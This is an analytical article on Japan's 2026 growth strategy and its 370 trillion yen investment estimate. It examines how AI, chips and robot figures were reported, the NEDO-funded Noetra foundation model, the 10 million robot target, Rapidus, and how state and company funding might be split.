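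American and Chinese companies already sell rides in driverless taxis, while most Japanese self-driving projects are still trials. The government wants 10,000 self-driving vehicles in passenger and freight services in Japan by fiscal 2030. For the 2030s, it wants Japanese companies to have about 25% of world sales of self-driving vehicles, the same as their current share of all car sales. The aim is to keep the car industry's position as the technology changes.

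### Counting every use of AI

An even broader definition is possible, because the government expects AI to change all 17 fields. A July briefing file, 内閣府's *経済財政運営と改革の基本方針2026* (2026), describes "AI transformation", or rebuilding work and management around AI, as the strategy's growth accelerator. Some items outside the table's six definitions also use or depend on AI. The optical network item (5.9 trillion yen) is partly a response to data traffic from AI. Three other items have AI in their official names: advanced medical devices (11.6 trillion yen), new composite materials (5.2 trillion yen), and cybersecurity products and services (1 trillion yen).

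Adding all of the digital and communications fields to AI and semiconductors gives 185.8 trillion yen, half of the total. This may be how the Daiwa Institute of Research got its figure of "about half" for AI and digital technology. That figure is fair for the two together but not for AI alone, since the sum includes hospital record systems, undersea cables and mobile phone networks. If every item that uses AI counted, games and medicines would be included too, and the share would no longer be very informative.

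### How officials and reporters gave the figure

At the June meeting, Takaichi gave figures of 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI and 78.5 trillion for physical AI and chips together. The larger figure leaves out vertical AI, so it is less than the total for the official field. Takaichi also said that building the domestic model would help bring about this investment. That is harder to accept for the whole 78.5 trillion, because chips for cars would need factories whether or not Japan had its own AI model.

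Japan's Prime Minister's Office rounded the 78.5 trillion yen up to 80 trillion in its one-page summary. That is reasonable for a summary, but it adds 1.5 trillion yen, which is more than the state's maximum contribution to the model.

Bloomberg's figure of 101.6 trillion yen for AI and chips, in the report by Yokoyama and Nohara, covers the whole official field. It is 23.1 trillion yen higher than Takaichi's sum of 78.5 trillion because it includes vertical AI. Articles give totals of 78.5, 80 and 101.6 trillion yen because they select different items from the same table, not because the budget is growing.

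Some headlines are less accurate. *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion* (Yu, 2026) gives the correct sum for the field. A third of that money is not for chips, and the rest includes chips for cars, but "AI chip push" makes it sound as if all of it were for AI chips. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan to Invest 3,500 Trillion Won in Growth Strategies Including Physical AI* puts the full total beside physical AI and semiconductors, which make up about a fifth of the investment. "Including" is accurate, but a reader could easily assume that those two make up most of it.

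The smallest sum, 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI, can also mislead, because companies would provide part of it. The title of a post on a company blog, *Physical AI and the JPY 10.5 Trillion Public-Private Bet* (Hamamoto, 2026), makes this clear. Hamamoto wrote that many readers had probably seen a headline saying that the government was putting in that amount.

ZeroHedge's headline exaggerates the most. Its $2.3 trillion figure is about 35 times the roughly $65 billion item that includes the model and the robots.

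News reports may also mention a figure of 144.4 trillion yen for physical AI. That is what Japan's Cabinet Office estimated in July as the economic ripple effect of the investment, and it is almost 14 times the investment itself.

### What else the total includes

About 253 trillion of the 395 trillion yen, or nearly two-thirds, is for products outside the broadest definition of AI. Several of these products are as large as the AI items.

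| AI item | Trillion yen | Other investment of similar size | Trillion yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical AI | 10.5 | Quantum computing | 10.3 |
| Vertical AI | 23.1 | New drugs that are the first or best of their kind | 23.4 |
| Physical and vertical AI | 33.6 | Games, anime, manga, music and film, to fiscal 2033 | 33.7 |
| Chips | 68.0 | Drugs and advanced medicine, the whole field | 64.1 |

Games alone would receive 24.5 trillion yen, more than twice as much as physical AI. If investment in both starts in fiscal 2026, games would average more than four times as much a year. Officials argue that companies invest too little in games because nobody can predict which will succeed. They want Japanese developers to expand from consoles into mobile and PC games, and to use income from established titles to pay for new ones. The target for all the creative industries is 20 trillion yen of overseas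 sales a year by 2033, slightly more than the value of Japan's car exports in 2025.

The medical investment includes 23.4 trillion yen for new drugs. This would support laboratory research, clinical trials and start-ups, with the aim of getting drugs approved in Japan, the United States and Europe at the same time. Another 20.8 trillion yen is for biopharmaceuticals, which are drugs made using living cells, and for treatments such as regenerative medicine. Japan imports many of these products and wants to make more at home. A further 7.2 trillion yen is for infectious diseases. It would help provide enough vaccine for the whole population in a pandemic and a six-month stock of the ingredients for important antibiotics.

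Energy accounts for 28.8 trillion yen, nearly three times as much as physical AI. That includes 6.2 trillion for hydrogen and related fuels, 5.1 trillion for offshore wind, 5 trillion for new types of nuclear reactor and 4.1 trillion for new solar cell designs, including thin, flexible ones. Indoor farms account for 4.6 trillion yen, more than four times the state's maximum contribution to the AI model.

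## Tracing the money for the AI model and the robots

The government may pay up to 1 trillion yen for the AI model over five years, but so far it has budgeted only the first year, at 387.3 billion yen. The target of 10 million robots has no purchase budget. The government plans to pay for research, data, trials and factory investment, and to buy some robots itself, and it hopes companies will then buy the rest. It included funding for the model in its draft budget in December 2025, six months before it published the 370 trillion yen estimate.

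### Who receives the money for the model

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) funds the model through NEDO, its agency for industrial research. NEDO set out the terms in its March 2026 call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領*. Applicants had four weeks to apply and had to propose one team for the whole project. Part of the team would build the model, and part would do the research behind it with universities and institutes in Japan and abroad.

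NEDO chose a joint proposal from Noetra and AIST, and the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced the decision on 30 June. NEDO's list of contractors, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, uses Noetra's former name, which translates as Japan AI Foundation Model Development. The list does not show how the two divide the money. Noetra develops and supplies the model, and AIST leads the research. As a public institute, AIST is not normally allowed to pass its share on to private companies.

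The fiscal 2026 budget allots 387.3 billion yen to the model, 77% of the 502.7 billion yen that the government budgeted for AI that year, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. Without the model, AI spending would have fallen from the previous year's 196.9 billion yen to 115.4 billion. The two contractors can expect slightly less than the full amount, because NEDO limited proposals to 383.4 billion yen for the year. The remaining 3.9 billion yen probably covers NEDO's own costs and the market studies it commissions separately.

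The payment is a commission, meaning that NEDO orders research and pays for it, although Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* called it aid and Asia Times wrote that Noetra would receive subsidies. Contractors on NEDO projects can often keep the patents from their work, and AIST's part follows that rule. But NEDO plans to own the intellectual property from Noetra's part, because it wants many Japanese companies to use the model and does not want one company to control it.

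NEDO explained why it pays this way in the project's basic plan, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*. A competitive model needs a great many GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and NEDO doubted that any Japanese company could afford them alone. It also wrote that whether a market exists for a general model could depend heavily on outside factors such as foreign export controls.

The second reason is the commercial risk that many Japanese manufacturers may have little need for a domestic model if they can keep using American ones on good terms. Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's chief executive, argued in Asia Times that a factory could have to stop production if a change in foreign law suddenly restricted the AI running it. For the state, the model is partly insurance against such a disruption, so it could be worth having even if it never becomes the best or most popular product.

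### Where the 1 trillion yen comes in

The 1 trillion yen figure does not appear in NEDO's call. NEDO asked applicants to propose their own five-year total, divided by year, and called those amounts provisional. The Star attributed the 1 trillion yen ceiling to media reports. In *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, Chen (2026) reported the same ceiling and wrote that payments after the first year would depend on progress.

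If the state pays the full amount, 612.7 billion yen remains for the last four years. That is an average of 153 billion a year, or about 40% of the first year's budget. The large first-year budget makes sense if the project has to order its chips early.

NEDO's first contract is due to run only until March 2028, although the project continues until March 2031. Outside experts will review the work every fiscal year, starting with fiscal 2026, and NEDO will decide after each review whether to continue. NEDO can also change, reduce or stop the project if the government's budget or policy changes, so Noetra could pass a review and still receive less than it expected.

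### What Noetra has to deliver

The main product is a set of trained weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that other developers need to run or adapt it. Noetra is to release them within Japan during the project, according to NEDO's project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. Robot makers and other companies could then use the weights to build smaller models for their own machines.

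The launch announcement, NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), gives the company's schedule, which closely follows NEDO's targets.

| Fiscal year, ending the following March | NEDO's target | Noetra's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | First yearly review | Begin building a reasoning model with strong Japanese |
| 2028 | A model that reasons about text, images, video and sound, and can produce artificial training data | A model that handles all four together |
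| 2030 | The same, plus physical properties and real spaces | A model designed for use in the physical world |

NEDO did not set a score that the model must reach. It expects to use existing tests of knowledge and reasoning, but thinks there is no established test yet for models that combine several kinds of data, so METI and NEDO will reconsider the measures every year. This is sensible because a score fixed in 2026 would soon be out of date. But without a published pass mark, officials have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as success, which makes "depending on results" a weaker condition.

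The construction schedule could also make it harder to stop the project. Noetra plans to start building a computing centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs in April 2027 and begin operating it in June 2028. yam News' *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) reported that the state would pay for the chips and that they would probably go to Sakai, near Osaka. Until the centre opens, Noetra will use computers run by other companies in Japan.

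The centre would therefore open about three months after the first contract ends. In the first two years, reviewers would have to judge Noetra on models trained elsewhere, while the most expensive equipment was on order or being installed. After a bad review, the state could still avoid the later payments, but it might already have paid for much of the hardware.

### What the companies contribute

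Noetra has 44 investors, led by SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda. Many of the others are manufacturers. According to NEC's announcement, the research team is centred on engineers on loan from the core companies, AIST, the AI company Preferred Networks and other organisations. The manufacturers could also supply data from their factories, which the government regards as Japan's main advantage in physical AI.

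The investors' money is separate from the state's 1 trillion yen. NEDO's eligibility conditions required applicants to have sound finances and research facilities in Japan, but not to match the state's funding. The AI model is therefore a poor guide to how the whole strategy would be funded, because most of the strategy's other products depend on large investments by companies.

### What has happened since July

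Noetra formally started work on 16 July at a presentation in Tokyo, which Akazawa and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended. yam News reported that Noetra would work with 13 research institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and the Institute of Science Tokyo, on subjects such as image generation and cooperation between people and robots. On 22 July, Stan (2026) reported in *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* that Tamba, who had left SoftBank to run the company, used that phrase to describe the project.

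NEDO scheduled the contract signing for late August, so its selection in June was a decision to negotiate a contract. Before signing, NEDO could still revise the research plan and reduce the budget.

At about the same time, ministries were preparing their requests for the second year's money. Officials from those involved in AI robotics met on 20 August to compile their fiscal 2027 requests. The agenda, Cabinet Secretariat's *第６回 AIロボティクスに関する関係府省庁連絡会議幹事会 議事次第* (2026), lists the requests but gives no amounts. At the end of the month, METI asked for 7.8 trillion yen for all its work, according to The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026). Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* reported that METI had planned to put 4.525 trillion yen of its request in the new category without a ceiling, which covers AI and semiconductors.

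The second year's money for the model is probably in that category. But METI's total and the 4.525 trillion yen both cover many other programmes, so neither can be treated as money for Noetra. Of the 1 trillion yen, only the first year's 387.3 billion had been budgeted as of 6 December 2026, because the fiscal 2027 budget was still undecided.

### The target of 10 million robots

The robot figure comes from the government's AI robotics strategy, which a committee of ministries adopted on 26 March 2026. The strategy aims to introduce "on the scale of" 10 million AI robots in Japan by 2040. An early overview, Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略*, had no such number among its goals, only the aim of turning hidden demand for robots into actual use. The committee amended the strategy on 27 May, according to Cabinet Secretariat's *【議事要旨】第３回 AIロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議* (2026). METI released the amended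 version, which includes the 10 million figure, on 30 June.

The number of fields also grew. METI's April briefing paper, *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026), listed 16, including small-batch manufacturing, logistics, construction, nursing care, farming, policing and defence. The ministries then added medicine as one field and restaurants and food manufacturing as another. The roadmaps for these two were still on the agenda as additions in August, so the 10 million figure was probably not a simple sum of 18 finished plans.

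The strategy mainly covers robots that can do several kinds of work. They may have wheels, two legs or four, and some also have an arm for handling objects. The strategy does not directly cover self-driving cars or drones. The first jobs on the government's list are indoor and outdoor inspection and transport, cleaning, loading goods, handling objects, and factory work such as welding and painting. Most of these do not need a humanoid, although Digital Today's *Japan to invest 100 trillion won in physical AI through 2040* presented the investment as a push for humanoid robots. Officials do not expect robots to do work that needs skilled fingers until about 2030 or later.

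English-language reports often describe 10 million robots "operating" in 2040, but the Japanese text uses a word that means introducing or installing them. A robot installed in 2029 and scrapped in 2036 could count towards total installations but would not be operating in 2040. The strategy does not make clear whether the government will count all robots installed or only those still operating.

The 10 million robots are a deployment target. The strategy includes no fund for buying them and no estimate of their cost. METI promised in June to help companies adopt robots, so the companies would decide whether to buy them.

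In April 2026, *Japan Sets 2040 Physical AI Goal as Robots Move Into Paid Work*, a page on the news aggregator Particle.news, reported about $6.3 billion to speed up deployment. This is almost certainly the ceiling for the AI model rather than a separate deployment budget, because it equals 1 trillion yen at about 159 yen to the dollar.

### What the state pays for instead

The AI robotics strategy is fairly critical of Japan's earlier plans to spread robots, from 2015 and 2019. Those plans led to trials and better cooperation between companies and researchers, but little mass production. Too few specialists could fit robots into difficult workplaces, and demand never grew large enough to support manufacturers. Buyers would not commit while robots were expensive, and manufacturers would not build factories without buyers.

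The government now wants to support both sides at once. Its one-page summary of measures, Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, and the full strategy describe several kinds of support:

- **Factories and parts.** The state would support investment in mass production of robots and of motors, gears and sensors.
- **Data.** An existing METI and NEDO programme, GENIAC, helps pay for computing power and for developing or buying robots that collect training data.
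- **Trials.** Companies would get help with testing robots at work, and a national centre would have mock factories and disaster sites.
- **Large orders.** The government would reduce the risk for big customers that commit themselves to buying robots over a longer period.
- **Public demand.** Public bodies would be steady early customers in disaster response, construction, defence and research.
- **Safety rules.** Officials plan a certification system and may make state support depend on it.

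The state will therefore buy some robots. Fire services would test them first and then receive those that work, and the defence ministry is considering larger orders after trials. Even a tiny part of the 10 million could matter a great deal to a young manufacturer, but only if the orders continue after the trials, which the earlier plans failed to achieve.

A delay at Noetra would also not necessarily stop companies from installing robots, because a separate project is building models to control them. NEDO has commissioned the AI Robot Association (AIRoA) to run that project from fiscal 2025 to 2029. AIRoA is due to publish a test version around June 2027, a year before Noetra's computing centre opens. Later versions are supposed to use Noetra's model as a base, which is how the model and the robots in the headline are connected.

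### Two ratios

The maximum state payment for the model is 0.27% of the strategy's total, or about 0.3%:

1 trillion yen ÷ 370 trillion yen = 0.0027

This small percentage is the model's share of the headline figure. The model's share of state spending would be larger, because the 370 trillion yen also includes company money.

The second calculation divides the investment planned for physical AI by the number of robots:

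10.5 trillion yen ÷ 10 million robots = 1.05 million yen per robot

Dividing the 10.5 trillion yen by 10 million robots gives about $6,500 each at the June exchange rate, but that isn't the price of a robot. The 10.5 trillion yen also covers research, AI models and factories, some of which would make robots for export. The 10 million figure includes only robots installed in Japan, some of which could be imports.

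The physical AI item cannot cover the full cost of the robot target unless robots become extremely cheap. Even at 1 million yen each, 10 million robots would cost 10 trillion yen. That would leave 0.5 trillion yen for all the research, factories and software, and the state may spend twice that amount on Noetra's model alone. At 3 million yen each, for example, the robots would cost 30 trillion yen, almost three times the whole item.

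The average would also hide large differences between machines. The strategy covers both robots that clean shops and robots that can enter burning buildings, and their prices are likely to be far apart. Buyers would also have to pay for repairs, electricity and changes to the workplace.

Taking ZeroHedge's headline literally would mean dividing 370 trillion yen by 10 million robots, which gives an even stranger result of 37 million yen, or about $230,000, per robot.

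### Whether they were the "next step"

The dates contradict the phrase "next step," which suggests that Japan announced a $2.3 trillion plan before moving on to the model and the robots.

| Date | Decision or announcement |
|---|---|
| Late summer 2025 | METI requests fiscal 2026 money for AI and chips without giving an amount |
| December 2025 | The government includes the model in its draft budget |
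| 10 March 2026 | The growth council discusses a draft investment roadmap that covers physical AI |
| 24 March 2026 | NEDO invites proposals for the model |
| 26 March 2026 | Ministries adopt the AI robotics strategy |
| 27 May 2026 | Ministries amend the strategy, which now includes the 10 million target |
| 24 June 2026 | The government publishes the 370 trillion yen estimate |
| 30 June 2026 | NEDO's choice of Noetra and AIST becomes public, and METI releases the amended robot strategy |
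| 21 July 2026 | The cabinet adopts the growth strategy |

Press reports in late 2025 already mentioned 1 trillion yen for domestic AI, but the formal decision behind the first payment came that December, when the cabinet approved the draft fiscal 2026 budget. The finance ministry's summary, *令和８年度予算のポイント* (2025), lists the development of an AI model for robots and physical AI among the projects receiving support. METI's earlier request, *令和８年度 経済産業省関係 概算要求等概要*, had not specified the amount for AI and chips. METI's summary of the draft budget in December put it at 1.239 trillion yen, up from 332.8 billion a year earlier. The 387.3 billion yen for the model is almost a third of that.

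The December decision started the project but did not commit the state to 1 trillion yen, because the budget was for one year. NEDO's basic plan also refers to the national AI plan that the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025, which called for research on energy-efficient AI models. The model therefore had a supporting policy and its first year's money before the government had a total for the 17 fields.

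There is still a good case for ZeroHedge's wording. Takaichi ordered the investment roadmaps in November 2025, so the model and the growth strategy developed side by side. SEISANZAI Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026) reported that physical AI was already in the draft roadmap in March. The final physical AI roadmap includes the domestic model, and METI called the model a key project of its robot strategy. The 30 June announcements also came six days after the estimate and were the next news about the programme.

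The growth strategy incorporated a model project that the government had already begun to fund and a robot target that ministries had already set, so "part of" would have been more accurate than "next step". The 370 trillion yen covers the years from fiscal 2026, so it should already include the money for the model. Adding the 1 trillion yen would count that money twice.

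## Separating government money from company money

The government has not published how the 370 trillion yen would be split between the state and companies. In two earlier programmes, it planned to provide about 13% and 20% of the money. The same shares of the new total would be 49 trillion and 74 trillion yen, but these are illustrations, and the true figure could be much higher. At Rapidus, a maker of advanced chips that the government treats as central to its investment policy, the state accounts for about 94% of the money so far.

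### No published split

The June and July versions of the table from Japan's Cabinet Office each give one amount per product that combines government and company money. The roadmaps for physical AI, chips, satellites and other products use the same combined amounts. The July outline of the strategy does not separate the two either, and officials do not appear to have published a breakdown since.

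The officials probably have a split between government and company money, because they used separate assumptions to estimate the state's part. They may have released only the total because publishing the split before the December budget decision would have given every ministry a number to demand from the finance ministry.

The July outline from Japan's Cabinet Office has another figure that combines state and company money, a target of 180 trillion yen for research and development from fiscal 2026 to 2030. That target covers research in the whole economy, so it is not part of the 370 trillion yen.

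Any split would also depend on what counts as state money. If a company builds a 300 billion yen factory with a 100 billion yen state grant, the split is clear. A state-guaranteed bank loan is harder to classify, because the bank provides the money and the state pays only if the company cannot. State purchases are also hard to classify, since a shipyard may use income from a navy order to pay for a new dock.

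### Setting limits on the state's part

The government's share of the 370 trillion yen should be at least about 1.6 trillion yen, even if it spends nothing beyond existing budgets. The total covers the years from fiscal 2026, and that year's budget includes about 1.24 trillion yen for AI and chips and 340 billion yen for naval ships. This minimum is very low because it covers only one year and a few of the 62 items.

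There is no official maximum for the government's share. The closest figure is the extra state spending in the government's simulation, which is 140 trillion yen, or 38% of the total. That figure excludes inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, the amount in actual yen would be about 160 trillion.

But 140 trillion yen could be too high, because some of the extra spending would go to regional projects and other policies outside the 62 items. It could also be too low. Takaichi told the June meeting that the simulation's 10 trillion yen a year would come on top of a separately managed budget for fields especially important to economic security, according to Cabinet Office minutes. The simulation also leaves out ministries' existing ordinary spending, some of which the 370 trillion yen may include.

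The simulation is still useful for testing claims about the state's share. To provide half of the 370 trillion yen, the state would have to spend 12.3 trillion a year for 15 years. If all of it were public money, as the phrase "spending plan" suggests, the state would have to spend 24.7 trillion a year, about two and a half times the extra spending in the simulation.

The simulation's other large figure, 410 trillion yen of private investment, does not show how much of the money for the 62 items would come from companies. It is larger than the combined total for those items, so it must include investment elsewhere in the economy.

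### What two earlier programmes planned

A second approach is to look at how the government divided the cost of similar programmes. Its schemes for green transformation and for AI and chips are reasonable models, because Akazawa, the industry minister, told the June meeting that the government was designing a new investment scheme to follow them.

The green transformation programme is a plan to cut carbon emissions while supporting industry. It aims for more than 150 trillion yen of investment over ten years, according to Japan.co.jp. The state's share is about 20 trillion yen, which it is raising through special bonds.

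The government adopted the AI and chip framework in November 2024. According to an April 2026 METI briefing, the government promised at least 10 trillion yen of public support over seven years and aimed for more than 50 trillion yen of combined investment over ten years. By the time of that briefing, the ministry had budgeted 3.29 trillion yen, about a third of the promised minimum.

The table applies these two ratios, and the simulation's extra spending, to the 370 trillion yen. All the results are illustrations.

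| Basis | State's share | State, trillion yen | Companies, trillion yen | Company money per yen from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green transformation, 20 in 150 | 13% | 49 | 321 | 6.5 yen |
| AI and chips, 10 in 50 | 20% | 74 | 296 | 4 yen |
| Simulation, if all the extra spending went to the 62 items | 38% | 140 | 230 | 1.6 yen |

The two earlier ratios come from plans, and neither programme has run long enough to show whether companies will invest as much as the government hopes. The AI and chip ratio also compares seven years of support with ten years of investment. If the government kept spending at the same yearly rate for the other three years, it would provide 14.3 trillion yen, or 29% of the 50 trillion. The same share of 370 trillion yen would be 106 trillion.

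The mix of products is different too. Games, mobile networks and medicines make up a large part of the 370 trillion yen, and companies already pay for most investment in those industries, which would lower the state's share. Defence equipment and the government's own computer systems would raise it, because the state is the main customer. Fusion and quantum computing would also raise it, because they are still far from earning much money.

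The two programmes also overlap, so they are not fully independent examples. For instance, all 387.3 billion yen of this year's budget for the domestic AI model is green transformation money that METI also counts under the AI and chip framework. Some of the 50 trillion yen is probably also part of the 370 trillion, since both include investment in Japanese chip factories, so adding the old programmes to the new total would count that money twice.

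### How the state tries to attract company money

In January 2026, the Cabinet Secretariat told ministries to include multi-year budget commitments and tax measures in their roadmaps so that companies could plan ahead. The strategy uses several kinds of support, which require very different amounts of company money.

A grant usually covers part of a project's cost. If it covers a third, the company pays two yen for every yen from the state. METI tightened the rules for its chip factory grants in May 2025. It now consults outside experts before approving a grant and again when the company reports each year. Companies also have to revise their plans if the market or the international situation changes. The reviews continue for as long as the company has promised to keep producing.

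A research commission, like Noetra's, can cover a project's whole cost. For chip research, outside experts review progress every year before METI releases more money. A commission can start a project that no company would pay for, but it brings in little private money at first. The government hopes companies will invest once the technology works.

The state can also buy shares in a company or guarantee its loans. If the company succeeds, the state may recover the money it spent on shares. A guarantee costs nothing at the start and can lead banks to lend large sums, but it moves much of their risk to taxpayers.

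The tax relief for the chipmaker that METI selected under a special law is small compared with the company's research commissions, which are worth up to 631.5 billion yen in fiscal 2026. According to METI, the relief reduces the registration tax and the local business tax that result from raising new capital. In its review of one of these measures, METI expected the relief to apply to 125 billion yen that year and to cost 330 million yen in lost revenue.

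State purchasing gives companies income instead of reducing their costs. The Cabinet Office's draft strategy of 30 June proposes "anchor tenancy" for satellites, in which the state becomes a steady early customer to attract private investment. The minister for ocean policy plans the same for marine drones, with purchases over several years. For start-ups, the government wants to pay for trials of new products through contracts that the companies can record as sales. This could help them raise money, since investors usually give more weight to a paying customer than to a grant.

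The finance strategy is meant to make more private money available. Banks face limits on how much they may lend to a single borrower, and the government plans to clarify the exceptions for large strategic projects. It also wants to change rules that discourage companies from issuing small or lower-rated bonds, and to set up a forum where the state and financial institutions can discuss investments. A revised corporate governance code and new guidance would encourage company boards to invest more in growth. These measures require little public spending, but they don't make unprofitable projects profitable.

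### Rapidus

Rapidus shows how these methods work together. Founded in August 2022, the company is building a factory in Chitose, Hokkaido. It plans to start mass production of 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced generation now in production, in the second half of fiscal 2027. According to its business plan, METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, Rapidus expects its income from operations to exceed operating costs from about fiscal 2029. It expects that income to cover its investment as well, and to list its shares, around fiscal 2031.

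Most of the state's money for Rapidus has gone into commissioned research. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026) gives maximum amounts totaling 1,722.5 billion yen up to fiscal 2025 and 631.5 billion yen for fiscal 2026. The state has also bought shares through IPA, its information technology agency. IPA paid 100 billion yen in February 2026 and another 150 billion yen in June, when Rapidus (2026) announced that the funding round was complete.

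These sums total 2.604 trillion yen, which matches the 2.6 trillion that TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), citing NHK, reported as the state's total so far. "So far" is slightly misleading, because the sum includes the maximum for all of fiscal 2026, which had only just begun.

Companies have put far less money into Rapidus than the government has. In February, 32 investors, mostly companies, put in 167.6 billion yen, more than the 130 billion Rapidus had expected. Rapidus says its capital was 424.95 billion yen on 5 June. The state provided 250 billion of that, which leaves about 175 billion from private investors, so roughly 7 billion must have come from earlier investments.

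| Source | Up to fiscal 2026, billion yen | Still planned or sought |
|---|---|---|
| State, research commissions | 2,354, at most | About 300 billion yen in fiscal 2027 |
| State, shares | 250 | A contribution of assets instead of cash |
| Companies, shares | About 175 | Private share capital of about 1 trillion yen |
| Banks, loans | None in the plan | 2 trillion yen or more, with the help of state guarantees |

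The plans in the last column come from a June paper by METI. It is unclear whether the 1 trillion yen target includes money companies have already invested. If it does, Rapidus needs about another 825 billion yen from them, nearly five times what it has raised. Rapidus also plans to use income from its sales. METI will decide on further state support for fiscal 2027 and 2028 after looking at the company's progress and how much private money it has raised.

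In August, the government was planning to give Rapidus another 150 billion yen, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Emirati news site 24.ae in *رابيدوس" سلاح اليابان في حرب الرقائق.. تمويل جديد بـ944 مليون دولاراً* (2026). The June funding was the same amount, but the state paid that in full, while the August funding was still a plan when it was reported.

The state's share should fall if Rapidus reaches its targets. With about 2.9 trillion yen from the state, 1 trillion in private share capital and 2 trillion in loans, the state would provide about 49% of the money. But if it guaranteed all the loans, it would carry the risk on about 83%. News reports could call either figure "the state's share", and both would be far above the 20% in the AI and chip framework.

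The framework's ratio could still be right, because established chipmakers with customers and profits can pay for more of their own factories. Rapidus had neither when the state began to support it. In April, it was in talks with more than 60 possible customers and had reached rough price estimates with about ten, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that none had committed to a large order by July. Taiwan's TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, so Rapidus will have to win customers from a competitor about two years ahead.

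Rapidus may still get orders. It forecasts that the world supply of these chips will fall 10% to 30% short of demand in fiscal 2030, and it hopes to attract customers by making small batches quickly. Until it signs a large customer, the government is spending mainly in the hope that banks and companies will invest later. A large customer would give them a much better reason to do so.

The state has deliberately limited its control. After its first payment it held 11.5% of the votes, and Rapidus's finance chief, Murakami, said private shareholders would normally have more than 80% even after the second payment. Many of the state's shares have no votes, but IPA can convert them into voting shares if talks fail to resolve a near-insolvency, a long absence of Rapidus's main managers, or fraud by the company. The state would then hold more than two-thirds of the votes. It also has a "golden share",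 which lets it veto important decisions that threaten economic security or its chip policy.

### Endo's objection and the replies

Noriko Endo, a professor at Waseda University and a member of the growth council, questioned the whole approach at the June meeting. She argued that companies make their own decisions in capital markets, so the state cannot force them to invest in fields it has chosen. She wanted the government only to create good conditions for innovation by changing labour law, removing regulations and making it easier for new companies to replace old ones. She also wanted companies to invest with world markets in mind, not only the Japanese market.

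Endo did support some state projects. In the same remarks, she asked the government to launch a plan for secure data centres spread around the country and powered mainly by nuclear energy.

Nobody at the meeting answered Endo directly, but several speakers defended the roadmaps. Akazawa argued that underinvestment was the main thing holding back the economy and that existing policies would not be enough to fix it. Satsuki Katayama, the finance minister, wanted the state to concentrate on effective measures and work with business to draw out private investment. Takaichi called companies the main actors in the economy and said the government had to work closely with them.

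The business federation Keidanren supported the plan. Its chair, Yoshinobu Tsutsui, praised the roadmaps for making it easier for companies to predict investment conditions, and promised that business would work to exceed the fiscal 2040 investment target. He also asked for cheap, reliable energy and more flexible rules on working hours, which is close to what Endo wanted. Tomoko Yoshino, head of the trade union federation Rengo, opposed such changes to working hours because deaths from overwork are rising.

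Eiji Hashimoto, chairman of Nippon Steel, made the best case for a larger state role. He asked the state to lead projects that are too risky for companies, at least in their early stages. His argument is a reasonable answer to Endo when a new technology could benefit the whole country but might ruin the first company to try it. It is less convincing for games or ordinary medicines, which companies already develop at their own risk.

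Endo is right that the government cannot order the investment, and the government does not claim it can. Yoshiki Shinke, an economist at the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, made a similar point in his July commentary, *【1分解説】戦略17分野の官民370兆円投資とは？* (新家, 2026). He wrote that the plan depends on whether the government can choose the right fields and create markets and rules that give companies enough confidence to invest.

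## Finding where the government's money comes from

The government plans to raise its part of the money in two ways. An investment framework in the ordinary budget would rely on taxes and ordinary government bonds. A special account would borrow early and repay the debt from profits on share funds that the Bank of Japan is selling. Ministries have requested 12.2 trillion yen under the framework for fiscal 2027, but as of 6 December 2026, the cabinet had not yet decided the budget. Officials had also not announced the size of the special account.

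### How the investment framework works

Japanese ministries normally have to keep their budget requests under a ceiling. Masazumi Wakatabe, a Waseda University economist on the economic council, told its meeting on 25 June that ministries under a ceiling might not propose enough investment, for fear of losing money for existing programmes. At the same meeting, Takaichi announced a budget category without a ceiling, the "Strong and Prosperous Japan" investment framework, according to Cabinet Office minutes. The cabinet adopted the framework in July.

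The Basic Policy from 内閣府, the Cabinet Office, and the finance ministry's request guidelines of 30 July set out how it works:

1. A ministry chooses measures that should greatly increase private investment in Japan or the economy's long-term growth rate. It normally bases them on a plan covering several years.
2. It requests the amount it thinks necessary, regardless of what it received the year before. It can also leave the amount blank.
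3. The finance ministry examines how much each measure would add to growth and how much private investment it would attract.
4. The cabinet decides total spending and the year's new bonds, at a level that should let the debt-to-GDP ratio keep falling.
5. Parliament votes on the budget, one year at a time.
6. The growth council checks the results and revises the plans. The economic council reviews progress every year and the whole fiscal plan about every five years.

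The removal of the ceiling applies only to the second step. The finance ministry can still cut a request, and the July outline from Japan's Cabinet Office lets officials change measures that attract little investment.

Nagahama, also on the economic council, supported budget requests that don't state amounts but wanted to keep the budget under control. He proposed a standard form on which ministries would state each measure's purpose, duration and effect on private investment. Without comparable information, the finance ministry would find it hard to choose between projects as different as a chip factory and a fish farm.

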